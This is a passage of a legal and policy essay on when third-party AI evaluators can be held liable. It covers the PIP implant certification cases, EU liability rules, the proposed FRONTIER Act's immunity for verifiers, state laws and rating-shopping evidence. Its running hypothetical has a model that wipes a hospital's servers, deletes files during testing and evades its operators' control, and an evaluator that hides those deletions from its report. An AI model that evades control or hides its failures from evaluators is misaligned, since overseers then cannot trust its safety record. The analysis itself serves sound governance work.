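An AI evaluator could easily be in the same position. Suppose the computing records that E reads account for only 100,000 of the million clean runs that D claims for M. Under *Schmitt*, E would have to find out why. That duty could tempt E not to read the records. To remove the temptation, a court or regulator would have to rule that E must ask to see some proof of the million runs before repeating D's claim.

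H's chances would depend on the country. The French courts' treatment of PIP's distributors suggests that H could recover financial losses in France if it proved that E's fault caused them. In Germany, H would need a rule that protects its finances, and the AI Act mainly aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. P's injury fits those aims much better than H's wiped servers do.

### What the certifier has had to pay

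Courts ordered further compensation after the provisional awards. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, with an average of €16,555. In January 2024, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024), another court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them from Britain, which is also an average of more than €16,500 each. TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal.

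If all 400,000 estimated victims received the average award from Aix, the total would be about €6.6 billion, more than twice TÜV Rheinland's 2025 revenue of €2.98 billion. The real figure will be far lower because most have never sued. Still, work for a single client exposed TÜV Rheinland to the kind of ruinous liability that Cardozo worried about.

Insurance appears to be covering most of the cost. TÜV Rheinland (2026) reports setting aside €216 million in 2025 for pending court cases and recording matching claims on its insurers. The company does not name the cases when explaining the sum, but they are probably the PIP litigation. Its operating profit that year was €242.3 million, and would have been about €26 million without the insurers' share. A small AI evaluator with weaker insurance would not survive such a year. TÜV Rheinland is now accredited to certify companies' AI management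 systems under the international standard ISO 42001.

A policy's terms matter as much as its existence. PIP's insurer, Allianz, had limited its cover to harm in France. A patient in Germany argued that this broke the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality, but the EU Court rejected the argument in 2020. E could buy a policy with a similar limit, and H might discover only after a failure that the policy did not cover H's country.

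### Certifiers that claim a state's immunity

When TÜV inspects cars in Germany, Langenbucher explains, it exercises delegated public authority, and anyone harmed by a careless inspection must claim against the state. When it acts as a notified body, it works under a private contract and is liable for its own mistakes.

In February 2006, the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and victims' relatives sued RINA, the Italian classification society that had also certified the *Erika*, in Genoa, alleging that its certification of the ferry had contributed to the disaster. RINA argued that it had acted for Panama, the ferry's flag state, and therefore shared Panama's immunity from foreign courts.

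In *LG v. Rina* (C-641/18, 2020), the EU Court held that an Italian court could hear the case unless RINA had used public powers that private parties do not have. Panama had delegated the work to RINA, but that did not by itself show that RINA had used such powers. RINA had worked for the shipowner under a commercial contract and had checked the ship against rules set by others.

The EU Court decided only whether the claimants could sue in Italy, not whether RINA had been careless. Still, its reasoning would make it hard for E to claim state immunity merely because a state had designated it. E's argument would be stronger if a law let E ban M from the market. If a public regulator had acted as the notified body, P would have to sue the state, and Langenbucher notes that such claims rarely succeed.

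### A right to sue rating agencies

The EU has given investors and bond issuers a right to claim damages from credit rating agencies. Article 35a of its regulation on rating agencies, in force since June 2013, covers infringements that an agency commits intentionally or through gross negligence. The infringement must be listed in the regulation and must have affected the rating. The list includes breaches of the rules on conflicts of interest and on analysing the available information thoroughly. Investors must show that they relied on the rating with due care, and issuers cannot claim if their own misleading information caused the infringement.

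An agency cannot exclude this liability, but it can limit the amount in advance if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law allows it. Claimants have to present detailed evidence, but the court must take into account that the agency may hold much of it.

On paper, the gross negligence standard is much better for investors than the actual malice rule. Gross negligence means serious carelessness, so investors do not have to prove that the agency doubted its own rating. Publishing the rating publicly does not protect the agency either. If a similar law covered E, skipping half of the planned tests might well count as gross negligence, but miscounting one result would not.

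Investors have hardly used Article 35a, and no published judgment appears to have awarded damages under it in more than 13 years. This is partly because national law defines "gross negligence", "damage" and other central terms, so the same mistake might lead to liability in one country and not in another. It is also hard to connect a breach of the rules to a particular rating. The EU's markets regulator fined Moody's €3.7 million in 2021 over conflicts of interest, but an investor would still have to show that a rating would have been different without those conflicts.

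Article 35a leaves investors free to bring ordinary negligence claims under national law. A legislature that wants relying parties to use a similar right against AI evaluators should define the key terms itself and let claimants see the test records early.

### The two liability directives

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects without requiring proof of carelessness. P could therefore sue D if M was defective. If technical complexity made it excessively difficult for P to prove the defect or its role in the injury, a court could presume whichever was too hard to prove once P had shown that it was likely.

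A certificate from E would not bar P's claim. D could use the certificate as evidence about M's safety, but could not reduce what it owed P by arguing that E tested M carelessly. D could still try to recover some of the money from E afterwards.

H gets almost nothing from the directive, because only individuals can claim under it. The directive covers loss of data, except data used for professional purposes. H would have to claim its $1.2 billion under its contract with D or national tort law.

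The directive does not list evaluators or notified bodies among those who can be liable, and Langenbucher concludes that they are still not "manufacturers". E's report would not be a defective product either, since the directive's preamble excludes information. The EU Court took the same view of printed advice in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. But if E also supplied a faulty monitoring tool that D built into M, E could be liable as the manufacturer of a component.

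National courts can still hold E liable for carelessness. In *Schmitt*, the EU Court confirmed that the previous product liability directive allowed such claims, and the new one does too. People like P will probably sue D under the new directive, because they need not prove that D was careless. If D goes bankrupt, as PIP did, E may again be the only defendant worth suing.

The proposed AI Liability Directive, published in September 2022, would have helped people who had to prove carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Langenbucher points out that it would not have covered certifiers, so its withdrawal makes little difference to E.

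### Opinions under European free-expression law

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression, including commercial speech. It also allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society, for example to protect the reputation or rights of others. Judges therefore weigh the evaluator's freedom of expression against the harm in each case. Europe has no equivalent of the rule that a claimant must prove actual malice.

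The European Court of Human Rights distinguishes facts from opinions. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), it held that a journalist cannot be made to prove the truth of a value judgement. Later rulings added that a value judgement needs a sufficient factual basis. This resembles the American rule in *Omnicare*.

A Swiss case about microwave ovens comes closer to a suit by D. Hans Hertel had written that food cooked in them was dangerous to health, and a manufacturers' association obtained an order that stopped him from repeating the claim. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the European Court ruled for Hertel, largely because he was contributing to a debate about public health. Nine years earlier, in *markt intern v. Germany* (1989), it had upheld an order against a trade bulletin that reported a customer's complaint about a mail-order company, giving the German courts wide discretion because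 the dispute was commercial. E would therefore want judges to treat its report on M as part of a public debate about safety.

German law has a more specific rule for product tests. In a 1975 case about a test of ski bindings by the consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest, Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave testers broad freedom to publish unfavourable judgements if they are neutral and competent, they try to be accurate, and their methods and conclusions are at least defensible. This freedom has limits, and in 2014 a Munich court barred the same organisation from repeating its claim that the chocolate maker Ritter Sport had passed off an artificial flavouring as natural.

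The German rule gives an evaluator less protection against the developer than *Sullivan* does, because a tester can lose that protection through poor work alone. If the evaluator carelessly passed a model that should have failed, the rule would also do little to protect it against a person the model harmed, since the court would still ask how well the evaluator had tested the model. TÜV's liability in the PIP cases likewise depended on how its auditors had done their work, not on whether a certificate was an opinion.

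E does have newer protection against abusive suits. Member states had until May 2026 to implement an EU directive that lets courts quickly dismiss manifestly unfounded claims over participation in public debate in cross-border cases. A suit by an American developer against an evaluator in Berlin would qualify. If D sued in the United States instead and won, a German court would have to refuse to enforce the judgment if it found the suit manifestly unfounded or abusive under German law.

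## American bills and laws that shield AI verifiers or certified developers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give licensed AI verifiers immunity from almost every claim that follows an AI catastrophe, often even if the verifier had lied. A verifier with that immunity would not need to argue that its report was an opinion. French courts, by contrast, have made TÜV Rheinland pay for careless certification. Several U.S. states have passed laws on AI verifiers, and where those laws affect lawsuits, they mostly help the developer that a verifier has approved.

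Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department.

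The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety framework, governance and monitoring achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Even without the bill, a court applying *Milkovich* would probably protect much of such a judgement as opinion, but section 5(q) would give much broader protection.

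### Section 5(q), clause by clause

The first clause makes an IVO "immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law". The only condition is that the IVO held a licence when it made the assessment. E would not have to show that it had followed its testing plan or taken any care, and H still could not sue if E later lost the licence. D also could not recover from E any of what it had to pay H.

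The clause mentions only the IVO. The bill lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment and requires the subcontractor to "stand in the place" of the IVO and meet the same obligations, but it doesn't expressly give the subcontractor the same immunity. If E hired a small biosecurity laboratory to run some of the tests, H could try suing the laboratory instead of E. H could also try suing the employee who signed E's report. A court might extend the immunity to both, but the text does not require it to.

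The immunity covers claims for loss "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The IVO must have assessed the model, which must be a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

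- It helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources could not.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The immunity would usually not apply if D sued E over an unfavourable report, because there would have been no catastrophe. The bill therefore protects E from lawsuits by people harmed by a false pass but not from a developer's lawsuit over criticism, even though the case for protection is stronger against the developer.

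It is less clear whether the immunity covers a report that E wrote for D's customers. The bill defines an "assessment" as the official review of a very large developer, which suggests that private work does not count as one. But if E had also carried out the official review, it could argue that it was immune from every claim about M's catastrophic risks, whichever document H had read.

The second clause contains the "sole exception". A person who suffers serious physical injury, or the representative of someone who has died, may sue if the IVO's wilful misconduct caused the harm. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from section 247d-6d of title 42 of the U.S. Code, part of a 2005 law known as the PREP Act. That law shields companies that make and distribute vaccines and other medical products for public health emergencies. Under its definition, the defendant must have acted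 in all three of these ways:

- intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose
- knowingly, without legal or factual justification
- in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit

Under the PREP Act, this standard is stricter than recklessness or any form of negligence. It is therefore harder to meet than actual malice, for which recklessness is enough. Section 5(q) would give E more protection than S&P and Moody's ever claimed under the First Amendment.

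The injured person must prove both the misconduct and its role in the injury by clear and convincing evidence. The verifier also has a compliance defence. If it acted consistently with section 5 and all the department's regulations, guidelines and recommendations, it has not committed wilful misconduct "as a matter of law", so a judge can end the case without a jury. This defence shouldn't protect a verifier that lies, since section 5 forbids knowing misrepresentations. It would help a verifier that used an officially recommended test it privately thought was poor, as long as it did not hide any important limitation.

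The remaining rules are procedural. The plaintiff may sue only in a federal court, which would generally apply the law of the state where the alleged misconduct took place. If E is based in California and P was injured in Ohio, California law would probably apply. P also gets no discovery (the process in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other) until E has had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge has ruled on any such request. P would therefore have to describe E's intentions in some detail without having seen any of E's files. Lloyds Bank's suit against Moody's failed partly because of a similar rule.

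### What H and P could still claim

Suppose that D is large enough for the bill to apply, that E had a licence, and that a court decides M evaded H's control when it wiped H's systems. H's negligence claim then fails. H's $1.2 billion loss is above the threshold, and the dispute about whether data counts as property would not help H because the bill includes intangible property.

H's fraud claim fails too, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury. Even if H found an email in which E's director ordered staff to hide M's deletions from the report, H could not recover anything from E. This shield is broader than the older protections, since neither *Ultramares* nor the actual malice rule protects a knowing lie.

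H's best reply is that no catastrophic risk materialised. H could say that M misused the server access H had given it but did not evade anyone's control. Destroying property is not on the bill's list of crimes, and the bill does not define "cyberattack". H would be arguing that the incident was an ordinary malfunction, while E argued that its own assessment had missed a catastrophe. E probably has the better argument if M ignored an instruction to stop. The case is closer if H's staff never noticed what M was doing.

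P can use the exception if the injury was serious, but has little chance of winning. If E carelessly skipped half of its planned tests, P loses. P also loses if E suspected that it had tested the wrong version of M and did not check, because that is at most reckless.

Suppose instead that E's staff saw M delete files in 3 of 1,000 tests and left this out to keep D's business. P could probably show a wrongful purpose and a lack of justification. But P would also have to show that the harm from M was highly likely to outweigh its benefit, and E would reply that a useful model with a 0.3% failure rate does not meet that test. E might win on this point even though it had lied. P would then have to rely on claims against D and H, which section 5(q) does not affect.

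### Losses below $1 billion

If H had better backups and lost only $900 million, and M seriously injured nobody except P, the harm would be below both thresholds. On the natural reading, no catastrophic risk would have materialised, and H could sue E for the whole $900 million. E would then be much worse off after a $900 million failure than after a $1.2 billion one.

E could argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise in part, because M's tendency to wipe servers created a foreseeable risk of losses above $1 billion and also caused H's smaller loss. The broad phrase "relating to" gives this argument some support. However, accepting it would extend the immunity to almost any loss from a dangerous model, and the thresholds would exclude very little, so a court should probably reject it.

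The thresholds apply to the whole incident, not to each claim. If M wiped a small clinic's files in the same incident as H's, the clinic could not sue E for its $50,000 loss. A court might have to decide how many incidents there were. If one faulty update led M to wipe the systems of 100 hospitals on the same night, at a cost of $12 million each, the total would be $1.2 billion and E would be immune. If the failures were spread over six months, each hospital could argue that it had suffered a separate incident and could therefore sue.

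Although H would want its loss to count as property damage in an ordinary negligence case, under section 5(q) it might argue that $300 million of the $1.2 billion was lost income, because it would do better with only $900 million in property damage.

### What a dishonest verifier would still risk

The bill requires the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence on several grounds, including a misleading plan, obsolete methods and a loss of independence from the AI industry. The department must also revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable risk mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the developer had failed to make them. Careful testing is no defence, so E could lose its licence over a mistake that no court would call negligent.

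But revocation would not compensate H. If E earned $2 million a year from each of five developers, losing its licence would cost it $10 million a year, which is less than 1% of H's loss. The department might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only three or four verifiers had one. And a single disaster would not prove that the mitigation had been inadequate, since a model whose expected benefits outweighed its risks could still fail badly.

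The bill also makes the lead partner responsible for each report. The partner must sign a certification that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to say so. If it identifies an imminent catastrophic risk, it has at most 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

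Section 5(o) forbids an IVO to "knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission" in a report, but the bill sets no fine for breaking this rule. Section 5(p) sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but only for developers. This may be a drafting mistake, because the list of provisions that can lead to a fine includes subsection (k). That subsection lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, and a developer could hardly violate it. The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction to enforce section 5 and might be able to seek one against a verifier, but an injunction would not punish past violations.

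Criminal law probably fills part of the gap. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and IVOs would send their reports to the Commerce Department. Section 5(q) covers only claims for loss, so it would not prevent a prosecution. The threat of prison may well deter the lead partner from lying, but it does nothing to prevent carelessness.

### The June draft and the bill's prospects

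The immunity first appeared in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office describes verifiers as "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". It doesn't mention catastrophic risk or any exception, although Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft had an exception for wilful misconduct. If the summary is accurate, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the immunity considerably.

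The sponsors also split the verifier's job in two. In the draft, licensed IVOs would both audit whether developers followed their own safety frameworks and judge whether those frameworks were adequate. Under the FRONTIER Act, any competent and financially independent third party can audit compliance, but only an IVO can judge adequacy. Because the immunity covers only IVOs, an accounting firm that wrongly reported that D had followed its framework could still face a claim from H under ordinary law, if it owed H a duty of care.

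For three years, the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, but it expressly preserved common-law remedies, which include negligence claims. H could therefore still have sued D.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The House also referred it to the Science, Space and Technology Committee. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Auditors that developers hire under the White House accord will not have this immunity, because a voluntary pledge cannot take away anyone's right to sue.

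### California's retreat from a shield for developers

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of a California bill. In the first version that dealt with AI, a developer could escape liability for personal injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified its model at the time. A later version reduced this protection to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The legislature also dropped the presumption before the bill became law on 9 September 2026.

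Suppose P sues D and proves that D never checked how M behaves when it controls a hospital's servers. Under the first version, D's certificate would still have defeated the claim. Under the second, P's evidence could have rebutted the presumption, and the case would have continued. Under the final law, an audit of M against a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a jury can consider the audit and still find D liable.

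The law directs a state agency to set up a system for designating IVOs by 2028. No developer has to hire one, and by its own terms the law is not a state endorsement of any model. Kalkar and colleagues describe a companion law, AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

SB 813 contains no immunity for verifiers. Its clause on audits applies to suits over a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI, a phrase that would not naturally cover a claim over E's report. P could therefore rely on *Hanberry*, the Californian case about the Good Housekeeping seal, and H could rely on section 552. Under the law, failing to comply with one of the state's standards does not create liability by itself, so H could use E's departure from a standard as evidence of carelessness but would need to prove more.

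### Connecticut's help in court

Connecticut gives developers a small advantage. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), originally House Bill 5222, sets up a pilot programme with up to five IVOs. It takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031. A developer can choose to have its model verified, then show the verification to a court if a private party sues over personal injury or property damage.

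The verification helps D only if the state approved the IVO to assess the kind of harm that occurred, so a verification that covers only biological weapons would not help D after M wiped H's servers. D cannot use the verification if D acted recklessly, materially misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO had required. D also cannot use it against the state's attorney general or any state agency.

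Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, says this "evidentiary support" gives companies a meaningful reason to volunteer, but that may be too optimistic. D could often show a court an outside report as evidence of its care without any new law, although hearsay rules might exclude a report whose author did not testify. The section creates no presumption in D's favour, and it prevents D from using the verification in some cases.

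The Connecticut law does not address a verifier's own liability, but it makes verification evidence admissible "solely" in private suits over personal injury or property damage. If a court decided that H's loss was purely financial, E could therefore argue that H may not show the jury the certificate it had relied on. A court would probably avoid such an absurd result, because the legislature was thinking about developers as defendants. The state could easily prevent this argument by adding a sentence about suits against verifiers.

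### Illinois, Ohio and Virginia

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. A developer that fails to get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

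Levi and colleagues describe penalties for developers but mention no penalty or immunity for auditors. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says that the law creates no private right of action, so H could not sue anyone merely for breaking it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York's AI safety law doesn't create one either. This doesn't make auditors immune, because H could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against a careless auditor, and the requirement to follow accepted standards would help H show what a careful auditor would have done. H would still have to prove that the auditor owed it a duty of care, which may be difficult because the audit concerns D's compliance with the law, not M's suitability for hospitals.

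In Ohio, HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would let the attorney general issue voluntary licences to IVOs, which would choose which risks to assess. Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that earlier versions of Virginia's bill would have created a licensing system much like the one in the federal draft.

| Measure | Status | Protection for the verifier | Protection for the developer |
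|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Pending in a House committee | Immunity for catastrophic losses, except death or serious injury from wilful misconduct | None in section 5(q) |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Immunity, except for wilful misconduct | Common-law claims survive |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | None | An audit is relevant but not conclusive; earlier versions had a full defence, then a presumption |
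| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law; pilot begins October 2027 | None | Verification is admissible in some private suits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin January 2028 | None mentioned by Levi and colleagues | No private suits for breaking the law itself |

### Arguments over the immunity

The sponsors have said little about why verifiers need immunity. Trahan's summary of the draft mentions the immunity in one sentence, without giving a reason for it. Most of the public debate has been about licensing and states' power to make their own laws, but the arguments on both sides also bear on the immunity.

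One reason for the shield is that evaluators might all refuse the work without it. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion in damage or more than 50 serious casualties, and few verifiers could pay for even the smallest catastrophe or buy enough insurance to cover it. The bill is also unusually vulnerable to a boycott, because developers' duty to hire an IVO begins only after the department has licensed one that can accept the work. If every qualified evaluator refused to apply for a licence, as the rating agencies refused consent in 2010, the duty would never begin.

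This is a good argument for limiting what a careless verifier must pay. Congress could, for example, cap damages at $50 million and require insurance for that amount. The argument is weak as a reason to protect fraud, because a verifier can avoid liability for fraud by not lying. Honest verifiers could still face false accusations that are expensive to fight, but the ban on early discovery already reduces that expense, and Congress could keep the ban for fraud claims while letting claims backed by real evidence continue.

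Supporters can also argue that licensing would discipline verifiers better than lawsuits would. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in the field. H may lose its case because it cannot prove that the skipped tests would have caught the fault. The department could revoke E's licence without settling that question, which gives a regulator one real advantage over a court.

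However, the threat of revocation depends on the office that enforces it. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the Act on this point. If that office had too few staff to check verifiers' work, E could keep its licence for years while its tests got worse. Negligence suits do not depend on the department's budget. Congress could improve the office, but H would still bear its loss.

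Flexibility is another possible reason. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King likes the bill because it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. An immune verifier could try a new way of detecting evaluation awareness without worrying that a jury would later call the method careless. That worry is reasonable in such a young field, but negligence law already allows competent professionals to disagree. The Australian judges, for example, held S&P liable largely for skipping basic checks, not for using an unusual model.

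Defenders of the immunity can add that the victims could still sue D. This argument is stronger here than for AI evaluation in general, because the bill requires assessments only for developers with billions in revenue, and they could probably pay H's $1.2 billion. But H must first win against D. If the case depends on whether D was careless, D will cite E's favourable assessment as evidence that it wasn't. H could therefore lose to D because E had approved D's safeguards, and then be unable to sue E for approving them. In a state that made the assessment a complete defence, as California once considered, H would lose both cases almost automatically.

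The PREP Act is the precedent for this kind of immunity, but its protection applies only after the government has issued a declaration about a health emergency, and it provides a compensation fund for people whom a covered product seriously injures. Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act applies all the time and has no fund. Congress could create one and charge the largest developers for it. The fund would answer much of the objection on behalf of P, and on behalf of H if it also covered property.

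Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raises another objection, that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft would have protected employees of AI companies who reported violations of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay if their employer retaliated. This matters for the immunity because P cannot demand E's files before the first ruling and would probably need an insider to reveal what E had known.

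The bill requires verifiers to keep their reports and supporting materials for at least five years, and the government can ask to see them, so officials might uncover a lie. But the bill exempts those materials from freedom of information requests. P would see only the developer's published copy, from which the developer may have redacted trade secrets and details of its safeguards.

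## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would face little risk of liability to H but would still have a reason to please its client. D chose E and paid it $2 million. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, because bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Relying parties could pay instead, as investors paid S&P until 1974, but anyone can read a published report without paying for it. If 200 hospitals split E's fee, each would owe only $10,000 but would still prefer to let the others pay.

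### Bias without a bribe

E hopes to test D's next five models for $2 million each. While testing M, E's staff make dozens of judgement calls, such as whether a strange log entry counts as a deletion, or whether to write "no sign" or "little sign". If they settle every doubt in D's favour, the report can mislead H without containing a lie. D doesn't have to ask for this, because E's staff know that $10 million of work depends on being invited back.

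The market can become more lenient even if no evaluator changes its behaviour. If developers keep rehiring the more lenient evaluators, those will grow and the stricter ones will close.

D can also get a false pass from honest evaluators by hiring several and publishing only the best result, which is a form of rating shopping. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model and a 20% chance of failing a safe one, with independent errors. If M is unsafe and D hires one evaluator and publishes the result whatever it is, H sees a false pass 20% of the time. If D hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, H sees a false pass unless all three catch the fault, so the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

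A safe model would get at least one pass about 99% of the time. If half of all models are unsafe, shopping therefore raises the share of published passes that are false from 20% to 33%. The two extra evaluations cost D $4 million, a small sum next to its $300 million contract with H. If all three reports were published and H went by the majority, an unsafe M would get past H only about 10% of the time, half as often as with a single evaluator.

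These figures hold only if the evaluators' errors are independent. If all three evaluators used the same tests and missed the same faults, D would gain nothing by hiring more than one. Evaluators with different methods together catch more faults, but they also give D more chances of a lucky pass if it can hide the other reports.

H's negligence claim against the evaluator whose report D published would fail even if the court rejected the opinion defence, because that evaluator took reasonable care and believed what it wrote. H has a better claim against D, which showed H one report and hid two that contradicted it. To prevent D from shopping for a favourable report, a law could require it to register every evaluation before the work starts and disclose the result.

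### When S&P began charging issuers

Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain this, because Moody's was rating the same bonds.

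S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. They rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, as one would expect if the fees were influencing the ratings.

However, higher ratings are not necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. It therefore interprets the higher ratings as more informative. This may be because issuers tell more to agencies they have hired. AI evaluators also depend on the developer's cooperation, but developers can cooperate without paying. METR, for example, got employee-like access to Anthropic without charging a fee.

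### More competition, worse ratings

A common proposal for improving ratings was to have more agencies, and Fitch's growth provided a test. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed as Fitch's share grew.

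As Fitch's market share grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P went up and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with better ratings. They were only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high.

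S&P and Moody's also rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers had not simply dropped the stricter agencies. Becker and Milbourn suggest that reputation may be the explanation. An agency resists pressure from a current client because its reputation will earn it money later, but competition reduces those future profits and so weakens its reason to resist.

Becker and Milbourn tried to rule out the possibility that Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were getting worse anyway. They found that Fitch's growth was not related to the demand for debt or to several measures of profitability, and that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong. They also addressed the problem by predicting Fitch's later share from its share in 1995. Bae, Kang and Wang disputed the finding in 2015, attributing it to unobserved differences between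 industries, so the finding is suggestive but not settled.

A larger supply of AI evaluators would make a boycott like the one in 2010 harder to organise. But if developers choose among those evaluators, it could also make their reports more lenient.

### Adjusting the model's answer

The mortgage boom let researchers study more closely how a rating agency's judgement can drift. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts, often mortgage securities, that pays its investors in order of priority. The slice paid first gets the AAA rating. Banks wanted that slice to be as large as possible because investors would pay more for it.

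*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how easily banks could shop for ratings. The rating agencies shared their software with the banks, so a bank often knew the probable result before it asked for a rating. If it disagreed with an agency's assumptions, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. AI developers can similarly run public benchmarks privately, then invite the evaluator whose test their model passes.

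Griffin and Tang used data from one of the three big agencies to compare the AAA slice of each of 916 CDOs with the size that the agency's own model allowed. In about 84% of cases where the agency departed from its model, the change made the slice larger, and the average addition was 12.1 percentage points. The fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model got the largest increases. Under the model, 42.6% of their value would have been rated AAA, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%.

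An agency may have good reasons to override its model, just as E may have good reasons to discount a strange test result. But neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance explained the agency's adjustments. Griffin and Tang (2012) report that CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. If the agency's analysts had known something useful that the model left out, those CDOs should have done better than the model predicted.

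This still does not show that money was the reason. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) provides better evidence by comparing two departments of the same agency. The department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored the CDOs afterwards, which had different financial incentives. An evaluator could copy this division by having staff who never deal with D rescore M's test logs before the report goes out.

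Researchers disagree about how much of the inflation came from shopping. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that slices rated by only one agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, which suggests that issuers had kept the most favourable rating. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. It also found that an agency raised its ratings above what its model implied when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This is called catering, in which an assessor changes its own findings to keep the client.

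H has no good claim against any of the evaluators if D shops among honest ones, but H can challenge E's opinion as insincere if E softens its conclusion because a competitor would have been more lenient.

### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce this bias comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire certified auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the state regulator. An audit firm could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and an audit often cost less than taking the readings would have, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

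Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system and changed four things for the others:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
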